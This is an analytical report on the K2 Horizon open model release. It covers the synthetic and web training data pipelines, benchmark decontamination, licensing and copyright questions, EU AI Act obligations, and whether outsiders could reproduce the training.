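TxT360-v2 is the only one of the five that consists mainly of text written by people. It extends *TxT360*, the corpus used to train K2-V2. *TxT360* combined 99 snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl with 14 other sources, such as court opinions and old books, and removed duplicates across all of them. IFM added two more web crawls. Three automatic classifiers then scored 7.75 billion documents for quality, and each document's best score determined its tier. IFM made its training subsets from the top two tiers, which contain 1.9 trillion of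 the 6.75 trillion tokens.

Judging each page by its best score is lenient, since a page needs a high rating from only one classifier. The sample records on IFM's dataset card, *TxT360 v2*, include an abstract about X-ray loops on the sun and an article on eye strain, but also spam for a custom-essay service.

IFM also appended questions to pages in the top tier, such as how often the letter "g" occurs or which words appear exactly three times. A program works out the answers, so the K2 Team calls them exact by construction. This is true for counting letters, but less so for questions about the people or places a page mentions most, because the program relies on a small language-analysis tool to recognise names.

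Math-Reasoning starts from about 250 million problems, over 80 percent of which came from templates. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions. GPT-OSS then rewrote Qwen's solutions as study guides (566 billion tokens) and as dialogues in five styles (1.5 trillion). More than 60 percent of the dataset is therefore rewritten from other text in it. The smallest part is 8.1 million tutoring dialogues in which one copy of GPT-OSS attempts a problem and another, which has the reference answer, responds with questions.

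For Pretrain-Behaviors, IFM took questions from Quora and from Natural Questions, a public research dataset, and had a language model write deeper follow-ups, about six million in all. A search engine that IFM built over 994 million web documents found eight documents for each question. GPT-OSS then used these documents to write texts in chosen forms, such as legal memorandums, lesson plans and counterfactual reasoning. This produced 1.1 billion texts, nearly 190 per question. The K2 Team describes four families of these texts. The dataset also contains games and rewrites, which the description of the pipeline does not cover.

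SFT-Reasoning is by far the smallest of the five. About a third of it is writing tasks with requirements that software can check, such as a word limit or a banned word. The rest comes from the pool of conversations behind K2-V2's fine-tuning data. IFM formatted these conversations in dozens of ways, from interview transcripts to screenplays, so that no single template would become one of the most repeated patterns in the training text.

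### How to make 259 million programming tasks

IFM had no large collection of programming problems to start from. A language model that gets the same request over and over tends to write similar problems, so IFM varied the request each time. The K2 Team describes these steps:

1. The pipeline takes a random snippet of 20 to 30 lines from a Python file in RefineCode, a large collection of source code.
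2. It pairs the snippet with one of 1,304 programming concepts. Each concept is a working implementation of an algorithm or data structure from one of two GitHub repositories.
3. It draws a set of attributes, which IFM calls diversity knobs. They set the difficulty, the precision of the request, the framing and one of 90 fields of application. Twelve yes-or-no switches control details such as whether the task includes starter code.
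4. GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher model, writes a task from the concept, snippet and attributes.
5. Filters discard tasks that broke off or exceeded 7,500 tokens. The pipeline also deletes the words "Good luck!", with which the teacher ended 73 percent of the tasks.
6. The same teacher writes out its reasoning and a solution, within a limit of 32,000 tokens.
7. The pipeline joins the task, reasoning and solution into one training document.

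One draw might combine a shortest-path algorithm, a snippet from a booking system, the field of logistics and a vague style of request. The teacher could turn these into a task about planning routes for delivery vans, using the snippet only as a hint for the setting and style.

The attributes allow 50.3 million settings, and combining them with the concepts gives

$$1{,}304 \times 50.3\ \text{million} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{10}$$

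possible requests, even before the choice of snippet. IFM went through RefineCode's 57 million Python files five times and asked for one task per file each time. That makes 285 million requests, of which 259 million produced a usable task. In three of the five passes, IFM restricted the attributes so that every task read like a vague request from a user.

The solutions have a median length of 8,600 tokens, and 11 percent hit the limit. IFM put 100.7 million of the shorter documents into pre-training and reserved 23.7 million longer ones for mid-training. It also published versions without the reasoning.

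Tasks based on the same concept share on average only 1 percent of their five-word sequences, so their wording varies. The ideas may vary much less, because one teacher generated about 200,000 tasks from each concept, and two tasks with different stories can have the same solution.

IFM also measured diversity by compressing samples of the reasoning texts in Pretrain-Behaviors, because repetitive text compresses better. Text from the final pipeline scored close to natural web pages and code, while text from an earlier version without search and attributes was far more repetitive. Compression detects repeated wording, so like IFM's other measure, it can miss an idea that a model repeats in new words.

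### Why IFM left most answers unchecked

IFM did not run the generated programs or compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers. The K2 Team argues that documents with errors are worth keeping because each token in pre-training is a separate example, with the preceding text as the question and the token as the label. If a document contains "2 + 2 = 5", the "5" is mislabelled but the tokens around it are still useful. A long solution with a wrong final answer may contain thousands of good tokens, and discarding it would also make the data less varied. IFM did filter out defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless repetition.

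The loss function shows when this argument works. Suppose that in some context the teacher writes a particular wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ and the right one otherwise. A model that gives the right token probability $p$, and the wrong one the rest, has an average loss of

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln p - \varepsilon \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-\varepsilon$. If the teacher makes the mistake one time in ten, the model learns to give the right token a probability of 90 percent and still prefers it. If the teacher makes it most of the time, the model learns to prefer the mistake.

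Systematic errors are therefore a bigger problem than scattered slips, which are fairly harmless. IFM's data is more exposed to systematic errors than the "2 + 2 = 5" example suggests, because GPT-OSS wrote so much of it that anything the model consistently gets wrong will recur throughout. An error in one of Qwen's solutions can also carry over into the study guide and dialogue that GPT-OSS made from that solution. And when an early step in a solution is wrong, the later steps may still follow from it correctly, so the document teaches the model to build on an error without correcting it.

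The K2 Team gives no overall error rate for the pre-training solutions, but some of its other results suggest a range. In the tutoring dialogues, which use problems with unusually long solutions, the tutor accepted the first attempt roughly 50 to 80 percent of the time. While preparing data for later stages, IFM also ran a model on 168,990 tasks, many of them in coding. The model solved 54 percent of all the tasks and 87 percent of those in science and mathematics. Errors in the pre-training solutions are probably rare in simple arithmetic and common in difficult programming.

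The best evidence for IFM's choice is the models' performance in mathematics. After mid-training, the 3.7B scored 88.2 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, compared with 81.2 for Qwen3.5 4B, a finished model of similar size. Unchecked answers therefore did not prevent strong results. However, the two models' training data differed in many other ways, and the K2 Team does not report a comparison between models trained on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data, which would settle the matter.

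IFM itself was stricter in places. For the checkable writing tasks, it kept only responses that met every requirement. In the last phase of training, it replayed only agent trajectories that had ended correctly. But the model also came to depend on a particular folder name because every trajectory from one coding pipeline used it, a failure that involved no wrong answers.

The argument is convincing for occasional mistakes but weak for mistakes that a single teacher makes habitually. Outsiders can now test it. Many of the template-based problems involve deciding whether a large number is prime, which a short program can check, so a researcher could sort the solutions into right and wrong and train small models on different proportions of each.

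### Third-party text, and how much of the mix is public

IFM prepared 9.4 trillion tokens of text from third-party datasets, including 7.5 trillion from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections. The K2 Team lists some of what it removed from those collections, such as the outputs of certain Qwen and Llama models. It says where to find the Nemotron datasets and Stack-Edu, a smaller code collection, but not where to find RefineCode, the largest source of code at 1.8 trillion tokens, which also supplied the snippets for the programming tasks.

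These figures cover the text that IFM had ready to use. How much a model trains on from each source depends on the mix, which is the share of each batch that comes from each group of sources. Training can use only a fraction of a source's text, or repeat the same text several times.

The table shows the estimated data mix for the four models that IFM trained on 22 trillion tokens. The K2 Team gives exact shares for an earlier candidate mix and says that IFM then moved about four percentage points from web text to multilingual and mathematical data.

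| Group | Share of mix | Tokens trained on | Prepared inventory | Published by IFM? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | 33% | 7.2 trillion | 1.9 trillion from IFM, plus question-answer text; 5.6 trillion from NVIDIA | IFM's own part |
| Source code | 13% | 2.9 trillion | 3.0 trillion | No |
| Code reasoning | 12% | 2.5 trillion | At least 1.9 trillion | Yes |
| Mathematical reasoning | 15% | 3.2 trillion | 3.3 trillion | Yes |
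| Behaviours | 16% | 3.6 trillion | At least 3.2 trillion | Yes |
| Instructions and conversations | 4% | 0.9 trillion | 0.1 trillion from IFM; 0.6 trillion from NVIDIA | IFM's own part |
| Multilingual text | 7% | 1.5 trillion | 1.9 trillion | No |

If IFM drew on the sources within each group in proportion to their size, its published data makes up about 52 percent of the mix, third-party datasets about 41 percent, and multilingual text 7 percent. The published share would be higher if IFM used its own web text more heavily than NVIDIA's. The web group affects this estimate most because it is the largest and the most divided between IFM's data and third-party data.

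The same figures suggest that other models wrote between 14 and 15 trillion tokens of the training text, or about two-thirds of the mix, which is more than the headline number implies. Roughly 10 trillion of these tokens come from IFM's pipelines. The rest come from NVIDIA's data, where some of the code and about three quarters of the web text that IFM took from Nemotron are synthetic. The synthetic web text consists of rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs.

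IFM started training the flagship before all its data pipelines were ready, then changed the data mix partway through, which brought the overall proportions into line with those of the other models. The prepared inventory contains nearly 22 trillion tokens, so the flagship, which trained on 15.1 trillion, cannot have used all of it. The November inventory lists the source datasets but not the shuffled batches, which would show what data each model trained on and when. Their absence also limits how closely an outsider could repeat a run.

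The multilingual collection covers 17 languages, but French and Arabic make up two-thirds of it. Much of the collection comes from public sources such as FineWeb2, a multilingual web dataset that anyone can download from Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page under an open licence. The Arabic text is probably the hardest to reassemble, because much of it comes from a corpus of web pages, books and news that researchers compiled for Jais, an earlier family of models.

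### Mid- and post-training data

The data for the later stages contains 106 million documents and 1.17 trillion tokens. The flagship model used about 2.2 trillion tokens in mid-training and SFT, so IFM must have made up the difference with pre-training text and repetition.

One of the largest parts of the training data combines real code changes with text written by a model. The K2 Team gave Qwen3.5-397B-A17B the records of about 21 million changes to projects on GitHub. For each change, Qwen wrote a task description, the developer's supposed reasoning before each edit and a closing summary. This produced 14.6 million documents totaling 181 billion tokens, which IFM did not publish. For K2-V2, by contrast, MBZUAI had linked to a finished mid-training dataset as well as the fine-tuning conversations.

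Outsiders can recover some of the later data almost exactly. IFM took 16.6 million examples from 30 public datasets, most of them NVIDIA's, and published the program that checks each example's format. About a quarter of the trajectories came from public sources like these.

The remaining trajectories came from IFM's own pipelines, some of which depend on services that change. For instance, IFM made about five million requests to a web search service and ran the browser tasks on live websites.

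Outsiders cannot regenerate at least one source, which is an exception to the K2 Team's statement that they can regenerate the later data. IFM converted an internal collection of 54,073 coding-agent sessions into 52,640 conversations in its training format, and code cannot recreate sessions that took place inside IFM.

### Choosing the mix by prediction

Before the main runs, IFM compared three mixes of the same sources by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. One mix was heavy in web text, one in mathematics and one in SFT-style data (questions or instructions with model answers). The SFT-heavy mix gave the best average over 13 benchmarks and the web-heavy mix the worst. IFM still chose the web-heavy mix because it expected the ranking to reverse at full scale.

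That expectation came from a calculation in two steps. IFM first trained 33 small models on each mix, with between 36 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and measured their loss on text that they had not seen in training. It expressed the loss in bits per byte, which makes models with different vocabularies comparable:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{average bytes per token}}.$$

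It then fitted curves showing how the loss fell with model size and training length, and extended them to models of 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens.

In the second step, IFM converted losses into test scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a linear formula to results from earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The inputs were the losses on ten sets of held-out text and a measure of how much probability the model gave to its own answers. IFM then applied these formulas to the extended curves to get the predictions below.

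| | Web-heavy mix | SFT-heavy mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of web text | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| Share of mathematical reasoning | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| Share of SFT-style data | 4.1% | 13.1% |
| Measured score, 1.5 billion parameters | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Predicted score, 3.6 billion | 51.8 | 49.6 |
| Predicted score, 7.0 billion | 53.6 | 51.3 |
| Predicted score, 31.2 billion | 57.4 | 55.1 |

The predicted scores for the mathematics-heavy mix at the two larger sizes fall between the other two, at 53.1 and 56.7.

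The K2 Team concludes that developers should choose the mix for the scale at which they will train. This is sensible, but the reversal is a prediction. The largest target has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the curves and about 340 times as much training text.

It is also odd that the web-heavy mix goes from 3.9 points behind to 2.2 points ahead exactly where the measured results end and the predicted ones begin. After that its lead barely changes, although the largest predicted model is almost nine times the size of the smallest. If web text helped mainly because larger models can absorb more of it, the lead should grow with model size. Since it doesn't, the reversal seems to come from the much longer training or from an error in the method.

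One test that needs little compute would be to apply the same calculation to the 1.5-billion-parameter runs and see whether it correctly ranks the SFT-heavy mix first. A stronger test would be to train a model like the 3.7B on the SFT-heavy mix for a few trillion tokens and compare it with IFM's own 3.7B checkpoint from the same point in training. This would not require training a 32-billion-parameter model, because the web-heavy mix should already be ahead at 3.6 billion. The finished K2 Horizon models can be used to check whether the predicted scores were about right, but not to check the ranking, since IFM trained none of them on the other two mixes.

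IFM would not have lost much by choosing the wrong data proportions, because the predicted gap at the largest size is about two points. The K2 Team concludes that new and varied data mattered more than the proportions.

### Test questions in the training text

A model can score well on a benchmark because its training text contained the questions. The K2 Team searched its data for questions from 208 benchmarks, using a modified version of a tool from Ai2, the developer of Olmo. The tool finds eight-token sequences shared by a benchmark question and a training document, extends each match as far as possible and scores the overlap, giving rare sequences more weight. IFM deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher against any of 18 benchmarks.

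It removed 88,625 documents in this way, and another 8,462 from two collections that it counted separately. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026 percent of its documents. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and its harder version MMLU-Pro accounted for 85 percent of the matches in the main count. No documents matched GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

This was a serious effort, but it leaves three gaps:

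- **Other benchmarks.** IFM left in any matches with the rest of the 208. Anyone who tests K2 Horizon on one of those should search the data first.
- **Benchmarks missing from the list.** The K2 Team says that the 18 are the ones on which it reports results. But the list does not include AIME 2026 or IFEval, a test of instruction following, and both appear in its results for the models after mid-training. Most of the web text is probably too old to contain questions from AIME 2026, but the data for later stages is newer.
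- **Paraphrases and translations.** The search cannot find a question in different words or another language, as the K2 Team acknowledges. This matters more here than for most models because so much of the corpus consists of rewritten text. IFM could delete a web page that quotes a test question and still train on a rephrased copy of it.

### What outsiders can check

IFM published the code of its search engine, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, so outside researchers could index the public datasets and search them for reworded test questions. A complete search would also have to cover the Nemotron data, which contains many of the rewritten web pages.

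Sample records in *TxT360 v2* include each page's web address, crawl date and location in the Common Crawl archive. With these details, a website's owner can check whether its pages are in the dataset, and a researcher can compare a cleaned page with the archived original. Researchers can also stream the data, so a small study does not need several terabytes of storage.

Researchers can also check the synthetic datasets by running the generated programs to see how many work, recomputing the answers to arithmetic problems, and looking for patterns from the teacher model that IFM missed. The K2 Team found many faults in its own pipelines by reading random samples, and it published the tool it used.

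## What the licences permit

Anyone can download K2 Horizon's weights and its five datasets. According to the K2 Team's November report, the models and all the datasets except TxT360-v2 are under Apache 2.0, a licence originally written for software. TxT360-v2 is under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0). In September, IFM had announced Apache 2.0 for the models and code, and said that the datasets would have their own licences, such as the Open Data Commons Attribution licence (ODC-BY).

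| Item | September announcement | November report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights of all six models | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Code | Apache 2.0 | Not mentioned |
| TxT360-v2 | Its own licence | CC BY 4.0 |
| The other four datasets | Their own licences | Apache 2.0 |
| Training logs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Datasets hosted by others | Their own licences | Their original licences |

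The licence is clearest for the weights. Cornelißen looked up all six model cards the day after the launch and found Apache 2.0 on each. He contrasted this with GLM-5.3, whose developer had recently released it under a custom licence. The dataset cards also agree with the November report where the two can be compared. IFM lists Apache 2.0 for both SFT-Reasoning and Pretrain-Behaviors.

The missing entry for code is probably an oversight, but it could matter because by default nobody may reuse code that has no licence. The 17 repositories may also have different licences. One of them is a modified copy of llama.cpp, which its original developers released under the MIT licence, another short and permissive licence. Anyone who wants to build on a repository should therefore rely on the licence file inside it.

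### Selling a fine-tuned 7B

Apache 2.0 allows a company, for example, to fine-tune the 7B on its own customer-support records and sell the result to insurers to run on their own machines, without paying a fee or asking permission. IFM cannot later withdraw the licence from a company that complies with it. The licence also covers any IFM patents that the model would otherwise infringe.

In return, the company must give each customer a copy of the licence, mark the files it changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. It may keep its support records and training recipe secret and put its own terms on its changes. Apache 2.0 does not require companies to share improvements, so a fully open model can become the basis of a closed product.

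The company can't use IFM's trademarks except to describe where the model came from. If it sues anyone claiming that the model infringes one of the company's patents, it loses its patent licence. It also gets no warranty, so if the assistant gives an insurer's customers wrong answers, or if someone claims that the model infringes their copyright, the company can't hold IFM responsible.

The notice requirements apply only when the company distributes the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, it doesn't have to pass on the licence. But MBZUAI presented the 7B as a model for phones, and releasing an app that contains the weights counts as distribution.

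The same business could face more conditions under the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, which sets revenue and user thresholds that Apache 2.0 does not. A company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than 20 million dollars in 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

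CC BY 4.0 affects a company only if it uses TxT360-v2. The company can mix pages from TxT360-v2 into its own dataset and sell the result, but it must credit IFM, link to the licence and indicate what it changed. It cannot add terms that stop buyers from reusing the CC BY material. The law is unsettled on whether a model's weights are an adaptation of its training text, so it is unclear whether the company must also credit IFM for a model trained on the pages. A credit in the model's documentation takes little effort, so most companies would do well to include one.

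### Rights in other people's pages

IFM can license only what it has the right to license. In TxT360-v2, that covers IFM's selection of pages and perhaps the questions it added, but not the pages themselves. The person who wrote an article about eye strain still holds the copyright in it, and IFM's CC BY label on the collection doesn't change that. CC BY 4.0 is explicit about this limit and doesn't guarantee that the material is free of other people's rights. It also doesn't cover privacy rights, which matter for web pages that mention private individuals.

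Some of the sources have licences that conflict with the CC BY label. The K2 Team lists Wikipedia and Stack Exchange among the sources of its web collection. Both publish under share-alike licences, which, unlike plain CC BY, require anyone who adapts the text to keep it under the same or a compatible licence. Carnegie Mellon University distributes ClueWeb, one of the two crawls that IFM added for K2 Horizon, under a research agreement. IFM may have had permission to republish those pages, but a commercial user would want to see evidence of it. The records are tagged by source, so a cautious user can leave out a source that causes trouble.

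The original *TxT360* was under ODC-BY, which covers the database as a collection but not the rights in individual items. Changing the licence to CC BY 4.0 gave IFM no new rights in anyone's pages. It also made the limits harder to see, because people use CC BY 4.0 to license text itself, so it seems to offer more. The European Open Source AI Index summed up the licences of K2-Think-V2, a reasoning model built on K2-V2, as "code and models under Apache 2, datasets complicated", which also describes K2 Horizon.

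IFM was more careful about licences for some of its data. It drew its mathematical problems from permissively licensed datasets. For the questions that train the models to abstain, it collected passages from openly licensed sources and recorded each passage's address, licence and date. Doing this for billions of web pages isn't practical, and most of them state no licence.

### What the law says about copying for training

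In the United States, the main question is whether copying text to train a model is fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. Two federal judges in California ruled on it in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He warned, however, that such copying would be illegal in many cases. By late 2026 the appeals courts had not settled the question for generative models.

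The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. Research organisations may do this for scientific research even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act refers to the same opt-out in its rules for model developers, so the text and data mining exception probably covers at least some training.

These rules mainly concern copies that a developer makes for its own use. IFM also distributes copies of the pages to the public, which copyright law treats as a separate act. The European exceptions cover copying and extracting text, but not publishing it. In an American court, the argument that won in *Bartz*, that training turns books into something very different, would be much weaker for a collection of complete pages that people can download and read. A developer that trains on the same pages without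 publishing them avoids this risk, so developers have a legal reason not to publish their data. The German non-profit LAION partly avoided this problem with its image datasets by publishing captions and links instead of the pictures, although links can break.

Copyright could also affect the weights. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, in a case brought by Getty Images, the High Court in London had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. If courts followed the Munich view, distributing a model that had memorised protected text could infringe copyright whatever licence the developer put on the weights. The company selling the fine-tuned 7B could then be liable, as well as IFM. Much of the training text is public,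 so an author could check whether it includes their work and then test whether the model reproduces that work.

### Text written by teacher models

For the large part of the pre-training text that other models wrote, the relevant terms are those models' licences. IFM removed Qwen2.5-72B's outputs from one of NVIDIA's instruction datasets and Llama models' outputs from another. Their licences may explain why. Alibaba requires anyone who trains a model on Qwen2.5-72B's outputs and releases it to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 and later versions go further and require the name of a released model trained on Llama outputs to begin with "Llama", so IFM would have had to rename its models to keep the Llama text.

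The two models that generated most of IFM's own synthetic text have much more permissive terms. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under Apache 2.0, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B under the same licence, adding only a short usage policy. Neither developer restricts training other models on the outputs. Alibaba has released different Qwen models under different terms, so a user can infer little from the name Qwen alone.

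For the last round of fine-tuning, the K2 Team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write tasks and demonstrate solutions. DeepSeek's terms are probably the simpler of the two. The company has used the MIT licence for its main models since R1 in January 2025, when it expressly allowed others to train on R1's outputs.

Kimi K3's licence raises a harder question, which is whether K2 Horizon is a derivative work of Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the licence of the earlier Kimi K2, which added only the requirement to display the name in very large products to the MIT terms. Moonshot AI kept that requirement for K3 and added the revenue rule for companies that sell access. Both rules also cover "derivative works", so if K2 Horizon were one, a large cloud company that offered it might need an agreement with Moonshot, despite the Apache label.

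The wording of the licence is against that reading. Moonshot defines the software as the weights, code and documentation, and two other clauses list outputs separately from the software. The licence also has no clause about training other models on K3's text. K2 Horizon learned from that text but contains none of K3's weights, so it is closer to a separate work than to a modified version of K3. Moonshot exempts internal use from its revenue and display rules, but only if the user does not make K3's outputs or "underlying capabilities" available to third parties. IFM trained a public model on K3's demonstrations, so it probably can't rely on that exemption, though it would need the exemption only if its business met the thresholds.

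The origin of some text is less certain. The K2 Team found that many of the models it used to generate text called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, and it rejected the examples in which this happened. Those models may have learned from Claude's or ChatGPT's outputs, or from web pages that quote them. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, but those contracts bind the customers who accepted them and don't automatically bind people who use the text later. Deleting the examples stops K2 Horizon from learning the wrong name, but it doesn't show where the generating models got their abilities. IFM's internal coding sessions raise a more direct question, because the terms of the model that the coding agent used would apply to IFM itself, and the K2 Team does not name that model.

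Much of Math-Reasoning may have no copyright for IFM to license because it is synthetic, and an American appeals court confirmed in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author. In that case, a user in the United States needs no permission, and IFM could not enforce the notice requirements of Apache 2.0. The label would still be useful as a public statement that IFM does not object to reuse. But if GPT-OSS copied a distinctive passage from a web document into the synthetic dataset Pretrain-Behaviors, the author's rights in that passage remain.

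### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The Act also covers developers outside the EU who offer models there, and under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository can count as offering it in the EU. The 0.9B model probably falls below the guidelines' compute threshold for general-purpose models, but the other five meet it.

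Developers of such models have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs
- publish a summary of the training content

Open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. K2 Horizon appears to meet these conditions. Kimi K3 probably does not, because the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require separate commercial agreements. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk above a certain threshold of training compute, and the flagship probably stayed below it.

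The exemption saves IFM little work, since it has already published most of what the first two duties require. The exemption doesn't cover the copyright policy or the summary, and the November inventory lists neither. Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers must name the large public datasets they used, the main websites they crawled themselves and the models that generated their synthetic data. The K2 Team's report already contains much of this, but IFM would have to add the largest sites from which it collected office documents and put everything into the required form.

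The copyright policy may need more new work. The K2 Team describes how IFM filtered web pages by language, address and quality and removed personal information, but lists no check for opt-outs. Common Crawl's crawler follows the instructions that sites give to automated visitors, which helps for the pages it collected, but not if an owner opted out after the crawl. Some of the pages are many years old.

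The company with the fine-tuned 7B model would have much less to do. Under the guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning on customer-support records would use a tiny fraction of that.

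## Whether outsiders can reproduce the training

Reproducing a model's training can mean three things. An exact replay repeats every step of the original run and produces identical weights. A rerun follows the same recipe and produces a different model that performs about as well. A check tests a single finding, such as the benefit of a smaller batch, and may need only a few small models or a look at the logs.

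Eric Xing said the release lets researchers reproduce results, according to a Reuters paraphrase in The Express Tribune, which doesn't specify which of these he meant. The technology site tbreak quotes him as saying that science depends on others being able to "follow the method, reproduce the result, and improve on it". That sounds like a rerun or a check, since a laboratory that repeats another's experiment expects the same result within some margin, not identical readings. The K2 Team is more specific and calls the release "a complete, transparent recipe for reproducing frontier models at various sizes", which is a claim about reruns.

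### What the code does

IFM trained all six models with xLLM, its own training framework. xLLM splits the weights and calculations across many GPUs, runs the training steps and saves checkpoints. It also converts finished checkpoints into formats that other software can run. IFM had already used xLLM for part of K2-V2's training. For K2 Horizon, IFM extended it to pre-training, so the same program now handles all training except reinforcement learning.

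For RL, IFM built RL360, which connects several existing programs. Harbor runs the agents in their sandboxes, SGLang generates the model's text, Megatron-LM updates the weights, and Miles coordinates the collection of attempts and the training. According to PyTorch's *Miles* (2026), Miles is an open-source framework from RadixArk. The RL360 repository specifies the exact version of each component and includes a reference training recipe. Without those version numbers, an outsider who installed the latest releases could get a system that behaves differently.

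Eval360 runs benchmarks. IFM used it to test both its mid-training checkpoints and the competing models it compared them with, because small differences in test setup can change the scores. The remaining repositories are mostly data tools, including Search360, the search engine used to make much of the synthetic text, and a toolkit for pre-training data with a viewer called party that displays random documents.

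IFM also relied on two programs that aren't listed separately in its November inventory. One submits training jobs to the cluster and relaunches them after a failure. The other monitors the loss and returns the run to an earlier checkpoint when the loss is abnormal. Both may be part of xLLM. The loss monitor's thresholds are absolute values chosen for one run, so an outsider would have to set new ones even with access to the program.

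### The recipe for the 36B-A4B

The 36B-A4B is probably the best candidate for a rerun. It uses only 4.7 billion parameters per token, and IFM trained it without RL, going straight from mid-training to SFT. The 32B followed the same route but needs about seven times as much computation. The K2 Team gives these settings for the 36B-A4B:

| Stage | Sequence length | Steps | Tokens | Learning rate |
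| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 8k | 1,100,000 | 21.92 trillion | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Mid-training 1 | 32k | 55,000 | 1.10 trillion | $4 \times 10^{-4}$, falling to $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Mid-training 2 | 128k | 25,000 | 0.50 trillion | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Mid-training 3 | 512k | 5,500 | 0.11 trillion | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Mid-training 4 | 512k | 10,000 | 0.20 trillion | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
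| SFT | 512k | About 13,600 | 0.27 trillion | $4 \times 10^{-5}$, falling to a tenth of that over the last 50 billion tokens |

Each batch contains 19.9 million tokens, which in pre-training means 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The learning rate starts close to zero and rises to its peak over the first 3,000 steps. Mid-training starts from the average of six checkpoints, taken every 5,000 steps from step 1,075,000 to step 1,100,000.

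The optimizer is AdamW, a standard method for turning gradients into weight changes. A gradient $g_t$ shows how the loss at step $t$ would respond to a small change in a weight. For each weight $w$, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.95\,v_{t-1} + 0.05\,g_t^2.$$

Leaving out some small corrections, it then updates the weight by

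$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} + \lambda w_t\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$, the weight decay, is 0.06. The second term pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Before each update, xLLM also scales the gradient down if its overall size exceeds 1.0.

These numbers are enough to configure a run, but the K2 Team's description has gaps and at least one contradiction. The team says that SFT for the 3.7B and 7B models kept the batch size of mid-training, and that steps 2,000 to 2,500 covered the last 50 billion tokens. At 19.9 million tokens per step, 500 steps would cover only about 10 billion. Someone rerunning either model would have to resolve this from the logs or the code. The team gives a table of RL settings for the flagship's five specialised versions, but not for the small models.

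### Exact replay

Outsiders can't replay the training exactly, and IFM probably couldn't either. An exact replay would be the strongest evidence that the published weights came only from the stated data.

An outsider would first need the same text in the same order, but the release omits some of the text and the order of the batches. IFM shuffled its web documents with fixed random seeds, so its software would reproduce their order, but only if the input files and configuration were identical. The seeds may well be in the repositories, but they are of little use to someone who has to reassemble the third-party and multilingual text and can't be sure of getting the same files.

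The release also appears to lack the optimizer states, which here are the values of $m$ and $v$ for every weight. The published weights may also be less precise than the ones IFM trained, because xLLM kept its main copy of each weight in four bytes and the final files use two. If the intermediate checkpoints use the same format, their weights are rounded too. If $m$ and $v$ also use four bytes each, a complete training state for the flagship would take up about 4.5 terabytes, six times the size of the published model.

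The missing optimizer states matter little for most research. With the settings above, $m$ mostly reflects the last 10 steps or so and $v$ the last 20, so a resumed run soon rebuilds them. IFM itself discarded the optimizer state when it changed the flagship's data after 210,000 steps, keeping the weights and raising the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. An outsider with that checkpoint would start the second phase almost as IFM did. The resulting model would still have different weights, because small differences grow during training.

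Even with all the files, rerunning the training can give different results, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of the additions can change the sum. In bf16, the 16-bit number format that IFM used for most of its calculations, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and their order can depend on timing, the type of chip and how many chips share the work. IFM combined gradients in a more precise 32-bit format, which makes the discrepancies smaller but doesn't remove them.

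The flagship's training seems to show this effect. When the loss jumped at around step 199,540, IFM's system restarted several times from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six attempts reached step 199,538. The loss spiked around there in five of them, starting at slightly different steps, but not in the sixth. If all six read the same batches, as the similar timing suggests, the same hardware gave different results from the same starting point.

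Engineers also decided by hand how far to rewind the flagship model's training after some of the spikes, so a replay would have to reload the same checkpoints at the same steps. The logs should show where this happened, but an outsider's run would have its own hardware failures and probably its own spikes.

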